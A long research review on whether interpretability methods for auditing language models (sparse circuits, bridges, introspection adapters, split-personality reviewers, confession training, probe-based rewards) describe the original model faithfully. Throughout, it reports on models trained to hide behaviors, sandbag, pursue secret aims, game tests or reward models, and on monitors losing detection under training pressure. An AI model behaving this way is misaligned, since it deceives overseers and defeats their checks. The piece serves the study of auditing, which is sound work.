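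The same kind of test would be easier for a model and its sparse version, because each head in one has a counterpart in the same position in the other. An auditor could take the nine heads that copy letters in the sparse GPT-2 and switch off the same nine in the original. If this damaged copying much more than switching off nine random heads, the finding would transfer at least in part. Switching off every head except those nine would be too strict a test, because the original seems to need around 61, and the nine might all be important but still be only a small part of how it copies.

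### OpenAI's bridges between a sparse and a dense model

In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead left the original dense model unchanged and trained a new weight-sparse model to match it step by step. Translators called bridges connect the two models before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and keeps only the largest values, and a decoder, which converts them back.

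The sparse model learns to predict text in the usual way, but the training objective also includes three terms for the match with the dense model:

- The encoders and decoders should predict one model's activations accurately from the other's.
- If the dense model processes the first few layers and the sparse model takes over through an encoder, the final output should match that of the dense model alone.
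- If the sparse model goes first and the dense model takes over through a decoder, the output should again match.

A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP sublayers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each sublayer to one model or the other. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all these mixtures, but they use only those that switch between the models once.

This is much stricter than matching outputs, because a bridged model has to reach a state compatible with the original's before every layer. A model that only has to match outputs can skip the original's intermediate steps. Within a layer, the bridged model and the original may still compute the next state differently.

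To test whether findings about the sparse model carry over to the dense one, the researchers found an important channel in the sparse model's circuit for closing quotation marks. This channel distinguishes single from double marks. They calculated how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted, converted that change through a bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A second test used a different sparse model bridged to the same dense model. The researchers changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, as after "while True", or in a new line, as after "return True". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

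These tests intervene on the original dense model, so they are better evidence of transfer than any overlap figure. But they show only that the sparse model helped locate information that affects the dense model's output. A decoder learns to predict dense activations from sparse ones, so it could link the quotation channel to the right information even if the two models processed that information differently. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict something less obvious, such as which attention head in the dense model copies the type of quotation mark, and then switch that head off.

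The researchers also chose both channels by hand, from simple tasks in a four-layer model. The abstract in the 2026 conference listing for Gao and colleagues still describes the results on existing dense models as preliminary. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* was released with code that includes bridge training, so other researchers can try the method. They would also have to address the main criticism that paper raises, that pruning can produce circuits the sparse model doesn't use. Wu and colleagues examined one released OpenAI model, csp_bridges2, that appears from its name to be bridged. Its circuits for different templates overlapped by only 26% and 35% on the two tasks, so an auditor would need to check several wordings before even turning to the dense model.

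### A conversion that changed how a classifier treats one word

The methods so far make the connections inside a model easier to trace. B-cos conversion instead makes it easier to calculate how much each input word contributed to the output. A standard unit in a network multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant. A B-cos unit drops the constant and computes

ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

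where ŵ is the weights scaled to length 1 and the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. With B = 1.5, a cosine of 0.81 leaves 90% of the signal, but a cosine of 0.04 leaves only 20%. The unit therefore responds mainly to inputs that closely match its weights. Without the constants, the whole model acts on any given input like a single table of weights, so the contributions of the individual words add up exactly to the score.

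In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and similar language models by replacing their units and then fine-tuning them to classify text. They compared these with models fine-tuned in the ordinary way from the same pretrained model. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.21 points on film reviews. Hiding the words that an explanation ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 14.63 points more with B-cos explanations than with the best standard methods on ordinary models.

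That comparison doesn't separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of changing the model. LIME, one of the standard methods, scored 13 to 19 points higher on the converted BERT models than on the ordinary ones, although another method scored lower. LIME's scores may have risen simply because the converted models react more strongly when certain words are removed.

The researchers also looked for a change in behavior, which few others in this field have done. They checked how often each hate-speech classifier labeled posts containing the word "black" as toxic:

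| | Share labeled toxic |
|---|---|
| Correct labels in the test set | 49.02% |
| Ordinary BERT | 52.94% |
| B-cos, B = 1 | 59.80% |
| B-cos, B = 1.5 | 56.86% |
| B-cos, B = 2.5 | 73.53% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the conversion makes models rely more on misleading word cues, especially when B is large. This changes the behavior an overseer would audit to learn whether a classifier penalizes posts for mentioning race. An audit of the converted model would overstate the problem in the original model.

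The evidence is weaker for the recommended setting of B = 1.5. The percentages fit a sample of 102 posts, of which the converted model would have labeled 58 toxic and the ordinary model 54. A difference of four posts could easily be chance. The increase at B = 2.5 is much larger, but that model also labeled far more posts toxic in general, so the word "black" may not fully explain it. Swapping the word for another in otherwise identical posts would show how much each model relies on it. At B = 1 the cosine has no effect, so any real increase there would have to come from other parts of the conversion, such as removing the constants, or from random differences between training runs.

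### Sparse circuits in unmodified models

Making a model sparse would be less necessary if ordinary models already had small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that they do, and that earlier researchers missed them by measuring the wrong thing. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output. Researchers had often looked for circuits in the output, but using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's importance reduced them further.

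About 200 of the more than 450,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when all other neurons were fixed at their average activation, and lost nearly all of it when only those 200 were fixed. The circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, which require separate training and reproduce the model only approximately.

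Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and sorted 23 with especially meaningful descriptions into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. But changing the group for the general idea of a state did not change the answer, so a group can have a plausible description without affecting the answer.

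These tests run on the original model, which is a great advantage for an auditor because the findings don't have to transfer from another model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They rewrite a pretrained model's weight matrices as products of other matrices, because training a separate sparse model may create what they call a "fidelity gap" between that model and the original.

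But a circuit with few neurons can still be complex. To preserve just over 80% of the verb preference, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons, while OpenAI's sparse model uses nine connections to close quotation marks. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their circuits also consist of MLP neurons, so they don't show which attention links carry information from one word to another, the part that Draye and colleagues simplify. They tested verb agreement on four sentence patterns, each with its own circuit, so the circuits may not apply to other wordings.

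An auditor with access to the original model's weights could still start with its neurons. If the resulting circuit is too large to understand, the auditor could use a sparse version to help choose which parts of the original to examine, and then switch those parts off.

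## Tests with planted behaviors and detachable adapters

Researchers can usually check an explanation of an ordinary language model only indirectly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Training a behavior into a test model on purpose gives them a known answer to check against. If the training for interpretability is in an adapter, they can also switch the adapter off and check whether what the model reports with it on is true of the original model.

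### Planting a behavior and confirming that it took

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of AuditBench's 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on chat transcripts, half of which showed the behavior. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional AI model, PRISM-4, had shown the behavior. These models also receive a system prompt (instructions given before any conversation) that identifies them as PRISM-4 but doesn't mention the behavior.

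Many of these models readily described their behavior when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected prompts that led the models to disclose their behavior, had another model remove the disclosures from the answers, and trained the test models on the edited answers. They used two versions of this training, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An audit could fail simply because the behavior was absent. To check for this, they wrote 50 scenarios designed to bring out each behavior and had a language model score the responses. Every test model showed its behavior more strongly than ordinary Llama did, even after the training against confessing.

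### One adapter for hundreds of models

Shenoy and colleagues released introspection adapters in April 2026. They train one as follows:

1. They fine-tune many copies of a base model, each with a known behavior. The adapter they tested on AuditBench drew on six categories of behavior, with 598 copies in all. One copy brings up tidal pools whatever the subject, and another plays down fire risks.
2. They write a first-person description of each copy's behavior.
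3. They attach the same new adapter to different copies in turn and ask general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. Training changes only the adapter, to make the correct description more likely.
4. They set aside a tenth of the behaviors for a further stage. The adapter produces several reports on each of these copies, and another language model scores them for accuracy. Training then makes accurate reports more likely than inaccurate ones.

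In step 3, the quantity to minimize is

L(A) = average of −ln p(description | question, M + Δ_i + A),

where M is the base model, Δ_i is the frozen fine-tuning of copy i, and A is the adapter. Because A is the same for every copy, the adapter can't succeed by storing one description. To describe a new model, it has to make use of something that the new model's fine-tuning left behind.

The answer key is flawed, however, because the copies showed their trained behaviors at very different rates, and some never showed them in testing. For those copies, the "correct" description is false as an account of what the model does. In a test on a smaller model, Shenoy and colleagues left out the copies in one category that never showed their behavior, and the results hardly changed. An adapter may therefore partly learn to report what a model was trained on instead of how it behaves. An auditor could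 then get a report of a behavior that the training failed to instill.

### How well the adapter did on AuditBench

An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the hidden behavior in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, which is black-box, and 53.2% for their second best. Shenoy and colleagues may therefore have used older results, and the adapter's lead may be one percentage point instead of six. The black-box tool also doesn't require hundreds of specially trained models.

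When the researchers questioned the models directly, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56. This is a lenient measure, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to pick the correct description out of the wrong ones.

The method works better on larger models. In the Qwen3 family, adapters correctly described new behaviors of familiar kinds 37.7% of the time in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. On AuditBench, whose behaviors are less like the training examples, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 10%, and adding more categories of training behavior stopped helping after five.

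A separate test used a model with many behaviors that serve a single aim. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores their responses. Researchers had trained the test model to exploit dozens of invented biases in reward models and to conceal this. Over 100 general questions, it reported 16 of 52 behaviors with the adapter on and 2 with it off. It never stated that it was trying to get high scores from a reward model, so an auditor would not have learned what connected the behaviors. One likely reason for this omission is that each example in the adapter's training had a single behavior to report.

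### Older behaviors and false reports

The behavior that worries an auditor may already be in the base model. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as base models and trained a new adapter for each, skipping the training stage that favors accurate reports over inaccurate ones. One model gives only positive feedback when the user works at Anthropic. The other writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem without solving it. Without an adapter, neither model had ever described its behavior.

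When the researchers planted these behaviors after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of reports were correct. When the behaviors were present throughout the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. It is somewhat surprising that any were correct in that case, since the adapter could have learned to treat anything common to all copies as normal. But a behavior that a developer instilled by accident before anyone built the adapter falls under this second, harder case.

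False reports are a larger practical problem. When the researchers attached an adapter to the ordinary base model, many of its reports described behaviors from the adapter's own training set. They also tried an adapter on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. It claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If 1 in 20 models sandbagged, a single response claiming it would be right only about 10% of the time:

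(0.05 × 0.330)/(0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10.

Asking many questions helps only if the rate of false claims is similar for all honest models, and the researchers had no ordinary model of this size to check this against. The reports' details were also wrong. They typically described models that give wrong answers on some subject unless the user supplies a password, which is how sandbagging worked in the training examples.

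### What else the adapter may change

Shenoy and colleagues don't report measuring the planted behaviors with the adapter on. Their accuracy figures don't require that measurement, because the researchers graded each report against the behavior they or others had planted in the model without the adapter. To that extent, the experiments test transfer directly. But it remains unknown whether a model that reports that it flatters users still flatters them while the adapter is on.

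Running AuditBench's 50 scenarios with the adapter on and off would settle this with little work. Suppose a model flatters the user in 40 of them with the adapter off and in 15 with it on. The model's report that it flatters users would still be true of the original model, but an auditor who left the adapter on while looking for examples would find far fewer than users see. If the adapter raised the number instead, the auditor would overstate the problem.

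There is reason to expect that the adapter changes the audited behavior somewhat. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the adapter may work partly by shifting the model into a persona in which hidden behaviors are more likely to come out. One of the researchers' own findings is consistent with the idea that an adapter's training biases what the model reports. When they added harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, to the training examples, correct reports of one group of misaligned behaviors fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. The audited models were the same, so the difference came from the adapter.

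Other evidence suggests that the adapter mostly brings out information that the original model already contains. An adapter limited to the simplest possible change in a single layer still achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance on Qwen3-14B. In a model with a planted habit of adding safety warnings to every sentence, words related to the habit appeared in the middle layers with the adapter off, but faded before the output. With the adapter on, they lasted to the final layer. This is a single example, but auditors need this kind of evidence because it comes from the original model's own activations.

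### An adapter that reviews finished answers

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, keep the adapter off while the model answers. They then switch it on and insert an instruction to review the answer honestly. The review ends with a pass or fail verdict. The software then deletes the review from the conversation so that it can't influence later answers. The adapter therefore cannot change the model's answers, however cautious or suspicious the developer makes it.

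To create training examples, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks, each with a neutral system prompt and one likely to cause misbehavior. If the task was to give feedback on an essay, the second prompt might tell the model not to upset the user. The target model answered under one of the prompts, and Claude wrote a review of the answer as the adapter's training target. Claude was given both prompts and told which one the model had received, so it had information that a reader of the answer alone would lack.

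The main test used the reward-model exploiter from the adapter experiments. Half of the responses under review showed one of its planted biases. The researchers also varied two parts of the training:

| Reviewer | Activations it reads | Source of training answers | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, no adapter | Original | None | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
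| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | Its own | None | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Test model with adapter | Altered | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Test model with adapter | Altered | Test model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Test model with adapter | Original | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Test model with adapter | Original | Test model | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

Two of these reviewers read the original activations, which the model stored while it wrote its answer, so the adapter affects only the review. The two that read altered activations process the whole conversation again with the adapter on. The answer's text stays the same, but the activations they read are no longer the ones that produced it.

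### Accuracy against fidelity

Altering the activations raised average accuracy by 11.2 points with one set of training answers and by 8.7 with the other. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter active from the beginning can strengthen signals of misbehavior as it processes text, making them easier to detect during the review. Of the two reviewers with unaltered activations, one missed 22% of the biased responses and the other wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones.

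The researchers trained each version only once. Each test used at least 1,000 responses, so random variation in which responses were sampled would change accuracy by only about a percentage point, but nobody knows how much accuracy would vary if they repeated the training. Both pairs differ in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring. They also tried two to four instructions for each version and reported the best result. For some versions, the choice of instruction changed accuracy by up to nine points.

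If an auditor only wants to know which responses are biased, the more accurate reviewer is the better choice. The researchers knew the right verdict for every response, so the reviewer's 96.0% score measures how well it judged the original model's answers. An auditor who wants to know why the original gave an answer has more reason to prefer unaltered activations. When the accurate reviewer writes that the model mentioned a country's population to please its reward model, it is explaining the answer after rereading it in a changed state. The explanation may be right, but accurate verdicts don't establish that. The auditor could test it by asking the original about topics where that bias applies and topics where it doesn't.

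Dietz and colleagues propose a compromise that they have not yet built. A few neurons would serve only the reviewer, gathering information as the model runs without feeding anything back into the original computation.

### Knowledge of its own reasoning, or clues in the text

The 96.0% doesn't all come from self-knowledge. Ordinary Llama, which had no information about the invented biases, caught 46.1% of the biased responses from the text alone. It might catch more with the same reviewer training, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

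In a separate experiment, they tried to estimate how much a reviewer relies on such clues. They trained Gemma-3-12B to review its own responses, then swapped the system prompts so that each response appeared with the wrong one. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points. When they trained Gemma to review responses by Qwen3-14B instead, the same swap lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Gemma had not written those responses, so it had no reasoning of its own to consult, and the 4.5 points must reflect clues in the text. The researchers attribute the remaining 4.7 points of the first drop to self-knowledge. They acknowledge that this is a rough estimate, since it assumes that clues are equally useful in both models' responses.

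The reward-model exploiter's training included synthetic documents, and some of its reviews named a fictional Oxford study. With the adapter on and no conversation to review, it also listed habits such as asking German speakers for tips. A model can repeat such details from its training documents without observing how it produces an answer. The method still succeeds for an auditor looking for hidden training, but the result is weaker evidence that it would find a habit no document described.

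The reviewer did work on most kinds of misbehavior missing from its training. A reviewer for Qwen3-14B was 90.6% accurate on topics it had not trained on, compared with 81.0% for a linear probe. The exception was fabricated statistics, on which reviewers did very badly without specific training. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, which would leave the reviewer nothing to find.

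### Training the weights that act

OpenAI introduced confessions in 2025. After the model answers a request, a system message prompts it to report what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts. The same weights produce the answer and the confession, with no separate adapter. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

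Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, since the model can point to the trick.

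One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the required number after a sentence whether or not that number was correct. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%. In other tests, training made the model much more likely to admit that its misbehavior had violated an objective, although results on a sandbagging test got worse.

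Their article compares confessions before and after training, but not ordinary answers. In the counting experiment, the model's answers became more deceptive, but the researchers were rewarding the answers as well as the confessions, so we can't tell whether confession training caused the change. Comparing this model with a copy trained on the answers alone would show whether learning to confess makes a model cheat more, less or equally often.

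### Self-report fine-tuning and its side effects

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, measured GPT-4.1's behavior before and after fine-tuning it on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each exchange, the model gives an answer, which is wrong half the time, and then states truthfully whether that answer was right.

They tested the fine-tuned model on longer tasks in which the system prompt gave it a secret aim and told it to keep that aim hidden. In one, the model had to book travel for a group while secretly using only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret aim. The fine-tuned model almost always did, and it almost never claimed to have one when it had none. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

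The fine-tuned model achieved the secret aims about as often as before, and a monitoring model was no more likely to detect the attempts. But each task had only 20 runs, so a fall from 18 successes to 14 on one task would not have been statistically significant.

Fine-tuning did change other behavior. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the fine-tuned model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, while the original did so 72% of the time. The fine-tuned model also tended to answer briefly without reasoning, so it did worse on difficult questions until the researchers told it to work step by step.

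The drop in obedience complicates the main result, because the order to keep the aim secret was also in the system prompt. Some of the confessions may be disobedience rather than honesty, although the researchers doubt that this is the main cause. They traced the drop to the training on wrong answers, but that training was also important for the confessions. When they trained the model only to admit errors that someone else had put in the conversation, it detected far fewer secret aims on two tasks and revealed no details on any of them.

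A developer can avoid the damage by leaving the original in service and using the fine-tuned model only for questioning. Li, Phuong and Tan gave the fine-tuned model records of tasks that the original had carried out and questioned it as if it had done them itself. It detected secret aims nearly as well as before, but it revealed fewer details and was easier to mislead with an innocent cover story. The fine-tuned model could also read the secret aim in the system prompt, which it could not do if the original had acquired the aim in training.

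### Explaining a model with a copy of itself

Fine-tuning a model to report on itself might change it enough that its reports no longer describe the original accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original fixed and training a copy to predict the results of experiments on the original. They compared the copy with a different model trained the same way.

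In one kind of experiment, they replaced some of the original's activations while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", using activations from a similar sentence about Rome. In the other, they removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question. The explainer had to predict whether the original's answer would change and what it would be. With Qwen3-8B as the original, the shares of completely correct predictions were:

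| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no such training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

This is good evidence of transfer, because the researchers graded every prediction against an intervention on the unmodified model. It also shows that a fine-tuned copy can still explain the original model.

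Close relatives of a model can share this advantage with exact copies. In a third task, explainers described what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of the model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions. An earlier version of Llama scored 77.0 and the chat version 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. Similar activations seem to matter more than size. An auditor may be able to use a lightly retrained relative of the deployed model, but results would probably worsen as training makes the two models less alike.

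### Reported and actual reasons for decisions

Li, Guo and colleagues asked about single interventions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked instead how much weight a model gives to each consideration in a decision. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying an apartment. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for example for ceiling height and floor space, and chose the option with the higher score

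S = Σ w_i x_i,

where x_i is the option's value on feature i and w_i is the weight. The models saw only the choices, never the weights.

The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state its weights. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Models without the training on choices could not guess these weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. After the researchers trained each model to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

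As in OpenAI's method, the model used the same model weights to make decisions and to report on them. A higher correlation could mean that the reports became more accurate, that the choices moved closer to what the model would say about them, or both. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the decision weights again after the second round of training, but they don't report how much those weights had changed. Comparing the old and new estimates would show whether learning to explain decisions had changed the decisions.

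The training also raised the correlation for characters whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that self-report can extend beyond planted preferences. But common sense could also explain the result, since the model's idea of what someone wants in an apartment probably resembles what most people want.

### Behaviors that nobody planted

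A planted behavior may be unusually easy for a model to report. Researchers choose it because they can describe it in a sentence, then train the model on thousands of examples or documents that all reinforce it. If a behavior arises by accident in ordinary training, the model might have no description of it to report. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed more readily than those trained on conversations. Their best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on the document-trained models, and its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the conversation-trained ones.

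Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such accidents in August 2026. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had made for their own purposes. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, so the researchers gave each version and its base model 1,523 such requests in 13 categories. A language model scored every response from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully compliant with the harmful request). The side effect in category c is

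shift = average score of the fine-tuned model in c − average score of the base model in c.

If the average for requests about fraud rises from 1.5 to 2.3, the shift is +0.8, and the correct report is that the model has become riskier in that category. The researchers trained adapters to report these shifts and tested them on new models and new categories. They averaged accuracy with a second measure that gives rare answers as much influence as common ones:

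| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter | 14.9 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 33.7 |
| Standard introspection adapter | 35.3 |
| Probe | 36.8 |
| New adapter | 41.3 |

The standard adapter barely beat a method that ignores the model. It did much better on new models in familiar categories, scoring 51.9 against 39.5 for always giving the most common answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 59% on AuditBench, because the base models are smaller and reporting a slight shift in risk is a different task from naming a strange habit. Still, they are the most direct evidence that success with planted behaviors may not carry over to accidental ones.

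The new adapter's better score may come at the expense of fidelity. In an ordinary fine-tuned model, each adapted layer passes on the base model's output plus the change made by fine-tuning. A standard introspection adapter adds its own contribution to that sum. The new one takes the base output and the fine-tuning change as separate inputs and puts its own calculation in place of the change:

- standard adapter: output = base + change + adapter(input)
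- new adapter: output = base + adapter(base, change)

While the adapter is on, the fine-tuning change reaches later layers only through it, so the model that writes the report may behave quite differently from the model it describes. Yoshida and colleagues also tried a version that passed the change on both directly and through the adapter. On one measure for Qwen3-14B, this version scored 26.6, with results that varied widely over three training runs, compared with 32.5 for the adapter-only version. They don't report how either version responds to the harmful requests with the adapter on.

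## Developers' reports and the dispute over training on interpretability signals

Developers usually want to preserve a model's behavior when they make it sparse or attach an adapter, but they reward a model according to a probe's readings in order to change its behavior. An auditor then has to ask whether the probe still measures that behavior after training. The evidence about this kind of training comes mostly from a company that sells the method and from experts' arguments, so it is weaker than the evidence from tests with planted behaviors.

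### How a probe's reading becomes a reward

Prasad and colleagues at the company Goodfire wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make up fewer facts. Checking a long answer properly means searching the web for every claim, which costs too much to do throughout training. They therefore had a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a set of answers in advance. They then trained four probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Two of the probes find factual claims and estimate whether each is made up, and the other two grade retractions and corrections.

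During training, whenever the probes flag a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. For a retraction or correction, the reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score.

The starting model judges legibility and relevance from the text. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a correction's scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 multiply to a reward of 0.72, while an unreadable correction gets almost no reward even with a perfect probe score. The researchers estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had done the checking.

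The probes read a frozen copy of the starting model, so the reward depends only on the text. A change in the trained model's activations can't raise the reward unless it also changes what the model writes. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes another system that takes rewards from the internal signals of a frozen scoring model.

### How much the model itself changed

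Goodfire's main result is a 58% reduction in made-up claims, measured with the probes still running on the trained model and the best of 32 attempts at each correction inserted into the answer. If the original model made up 100 claims, the trained model on its own would make up about 90. Inserting corrections as the model writes prevents about 35 more, because later claims no longer build on the mistake and the model becomes more careful. The corrections themselves deal with another 13, leaving 42.

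Training changed the model's ordinary behavior by about 10%. Much of the rest doesn't depend on training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting corrections into the original model's answers already prevented 24.9% of made-up claims by changing the text that followed.

Both models made about 63 factual claims per answer, so the 10% doesn't come from making fewer claims. On ten standard benchmarks, none of which measures flattery or deception, scores changed by at most one point, except on MMLU, where they fell by two.

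### Whether the probes still worked

On the trained model's answers without inserted corrections, 88% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were made up, and the probes caught 61% of all made-up claims, so the monitor was still useful. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 0.94 that the claim-classifying probe scored in earlier tests (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), because that score was a different measure, taken on the original model's activations with Gemini marking where each claim began and ended. To show whether training had weakened the monitor, the researchers would need the same two percentages for the original model under the same conditions.

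The difference matters because a model can seem to have improved when the probe has only become weaker. If the probes had caught 70% of made-up claims before training and 61% afterwards, the number of correct detections would have fallen by 13% with no change in how often the model made up facts. That is more than the real improvement of 10%. Goodfire avoided this error by measuring the improvement with Gemini instead of the probes. Gemini had also labeled the probes' training data, though, so any mistake it makes consistently could affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

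The monitoring probes also never contributed to the reward. They only selected claims for the model to reconsider, so the fact that they still worked after training is weak evidence about what happens to a probe that a developer optimizes against. The relevant probes are those for retractions and corrections, which Prasad and colleagues used to pick the best of 32 attempts, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were almost the same. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run, in which the frozen copy had removed any direct pressure on the trained model's activations.

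Nobody knows how much more training the probes would withstand. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said in *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that the team stopped because further training made the model incoherent before the probes failed. Other setups fail sooner. *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles. A probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward, so an accurate probe is not necessarily safe to use as a reward.

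Goodfire has a financial interest in these results. The interview followed a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1.25 billion, and its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that its contracts start in the seven figures. Goodfire also sells access to Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, for $1,000 per user per month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. It announced Silico with a reproduction of the hallucination method. Balsam pointed out that Goodfire also sells monitoring, so making models impossible to monitor would hurt its business. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but customers still need independent tests.

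### The case against training on the tools used for inspection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) makes the best-known objection in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to find out how the model produced it. A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared interpretability to a test set, the examples developers keep out of training to check what a model has really learned. He wrote that developers should be "very hesitant" to train production models on interpretability outputs.

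The argument has three premises:

1. Optimizing a model against a measure makes the measure less reliable, because training rewards whatever improves the score, including bad behavior that the measure misses.
2. Overseers need some tools that played no part in training, or they can't tell whether the training worked.
3. Training on one interpretability tool also weakens the others, or leaves too few that are independent of it.

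If all three premises hold, training on interpretability signals removes evidence that an audit needs. People who make this argument often leave out the third premise, but if it is false, the developer could train on one tool and audit with another.

Experiments support the first premise, having found that models can keep a penalized behavior while the monitor stops detecting it. But *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that training on a monitor's output produces partly the desired behavior and partly hidden misbehavior. The probe gives a low reading in both cases, so an auditor can't use it to tell them apart.

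Amodei adds that a test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it directly. Suppose that a tool misses a certain problem 5% of the time, and that a developer keeps adjusting the training and testing again until the tool finds nothing. If none of the adjustments fixes the problem and the tool's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

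An auditor who sees only the last test would think the chance of a miss was 5%.

### Nanda's case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied to critics of Goodfire in February 2026 with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, in which he mainly disputes the premise that optimizing against a measure ruins it. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of what developers want, and developers accept this when the measure is based on outputs. Nanda sees no reason in principle to treat internals differently. He expects training to take the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to defeat than the desired behavior is to learn. That may explain Goodfire's result, since a model can fairly easily learn to admit that it is unsure of a fact.

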